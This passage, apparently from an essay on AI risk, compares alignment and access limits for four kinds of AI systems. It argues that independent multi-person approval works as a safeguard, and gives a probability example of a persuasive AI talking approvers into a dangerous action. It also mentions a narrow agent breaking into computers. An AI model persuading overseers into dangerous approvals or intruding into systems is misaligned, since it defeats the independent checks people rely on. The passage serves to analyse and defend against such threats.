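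Neither alignment nor limits on access would deal with all four cases in the table. A broad agent needs both, since either might fail. For a narrow agent that breaks into computers, secure software and independent approvals would help even if nobody understood its aims. Alignment does little to prevent people from gaining dominance through a broad adviser, and could make this easier if the adviser's only aim is to serve its owner. The remedy is to limit the owner's power through courts, elections, treaties and rules about who may use the system and for what. For a narrow calculator, it may be enough to test it properly, keep it from people who would misuse it and have someone check its warnings before acting on them.

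Requiring several people's approval could help in all four cases, provided they judge independently. If a persuasive AI, or an ambitious official with an AI adviser, has a 20 per cent chance of persuading any one person to approve a dangerous action, the chance of persuading three people separately is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. But if all three follow the same AI's advice, the chance could be as high as 20 per cent.
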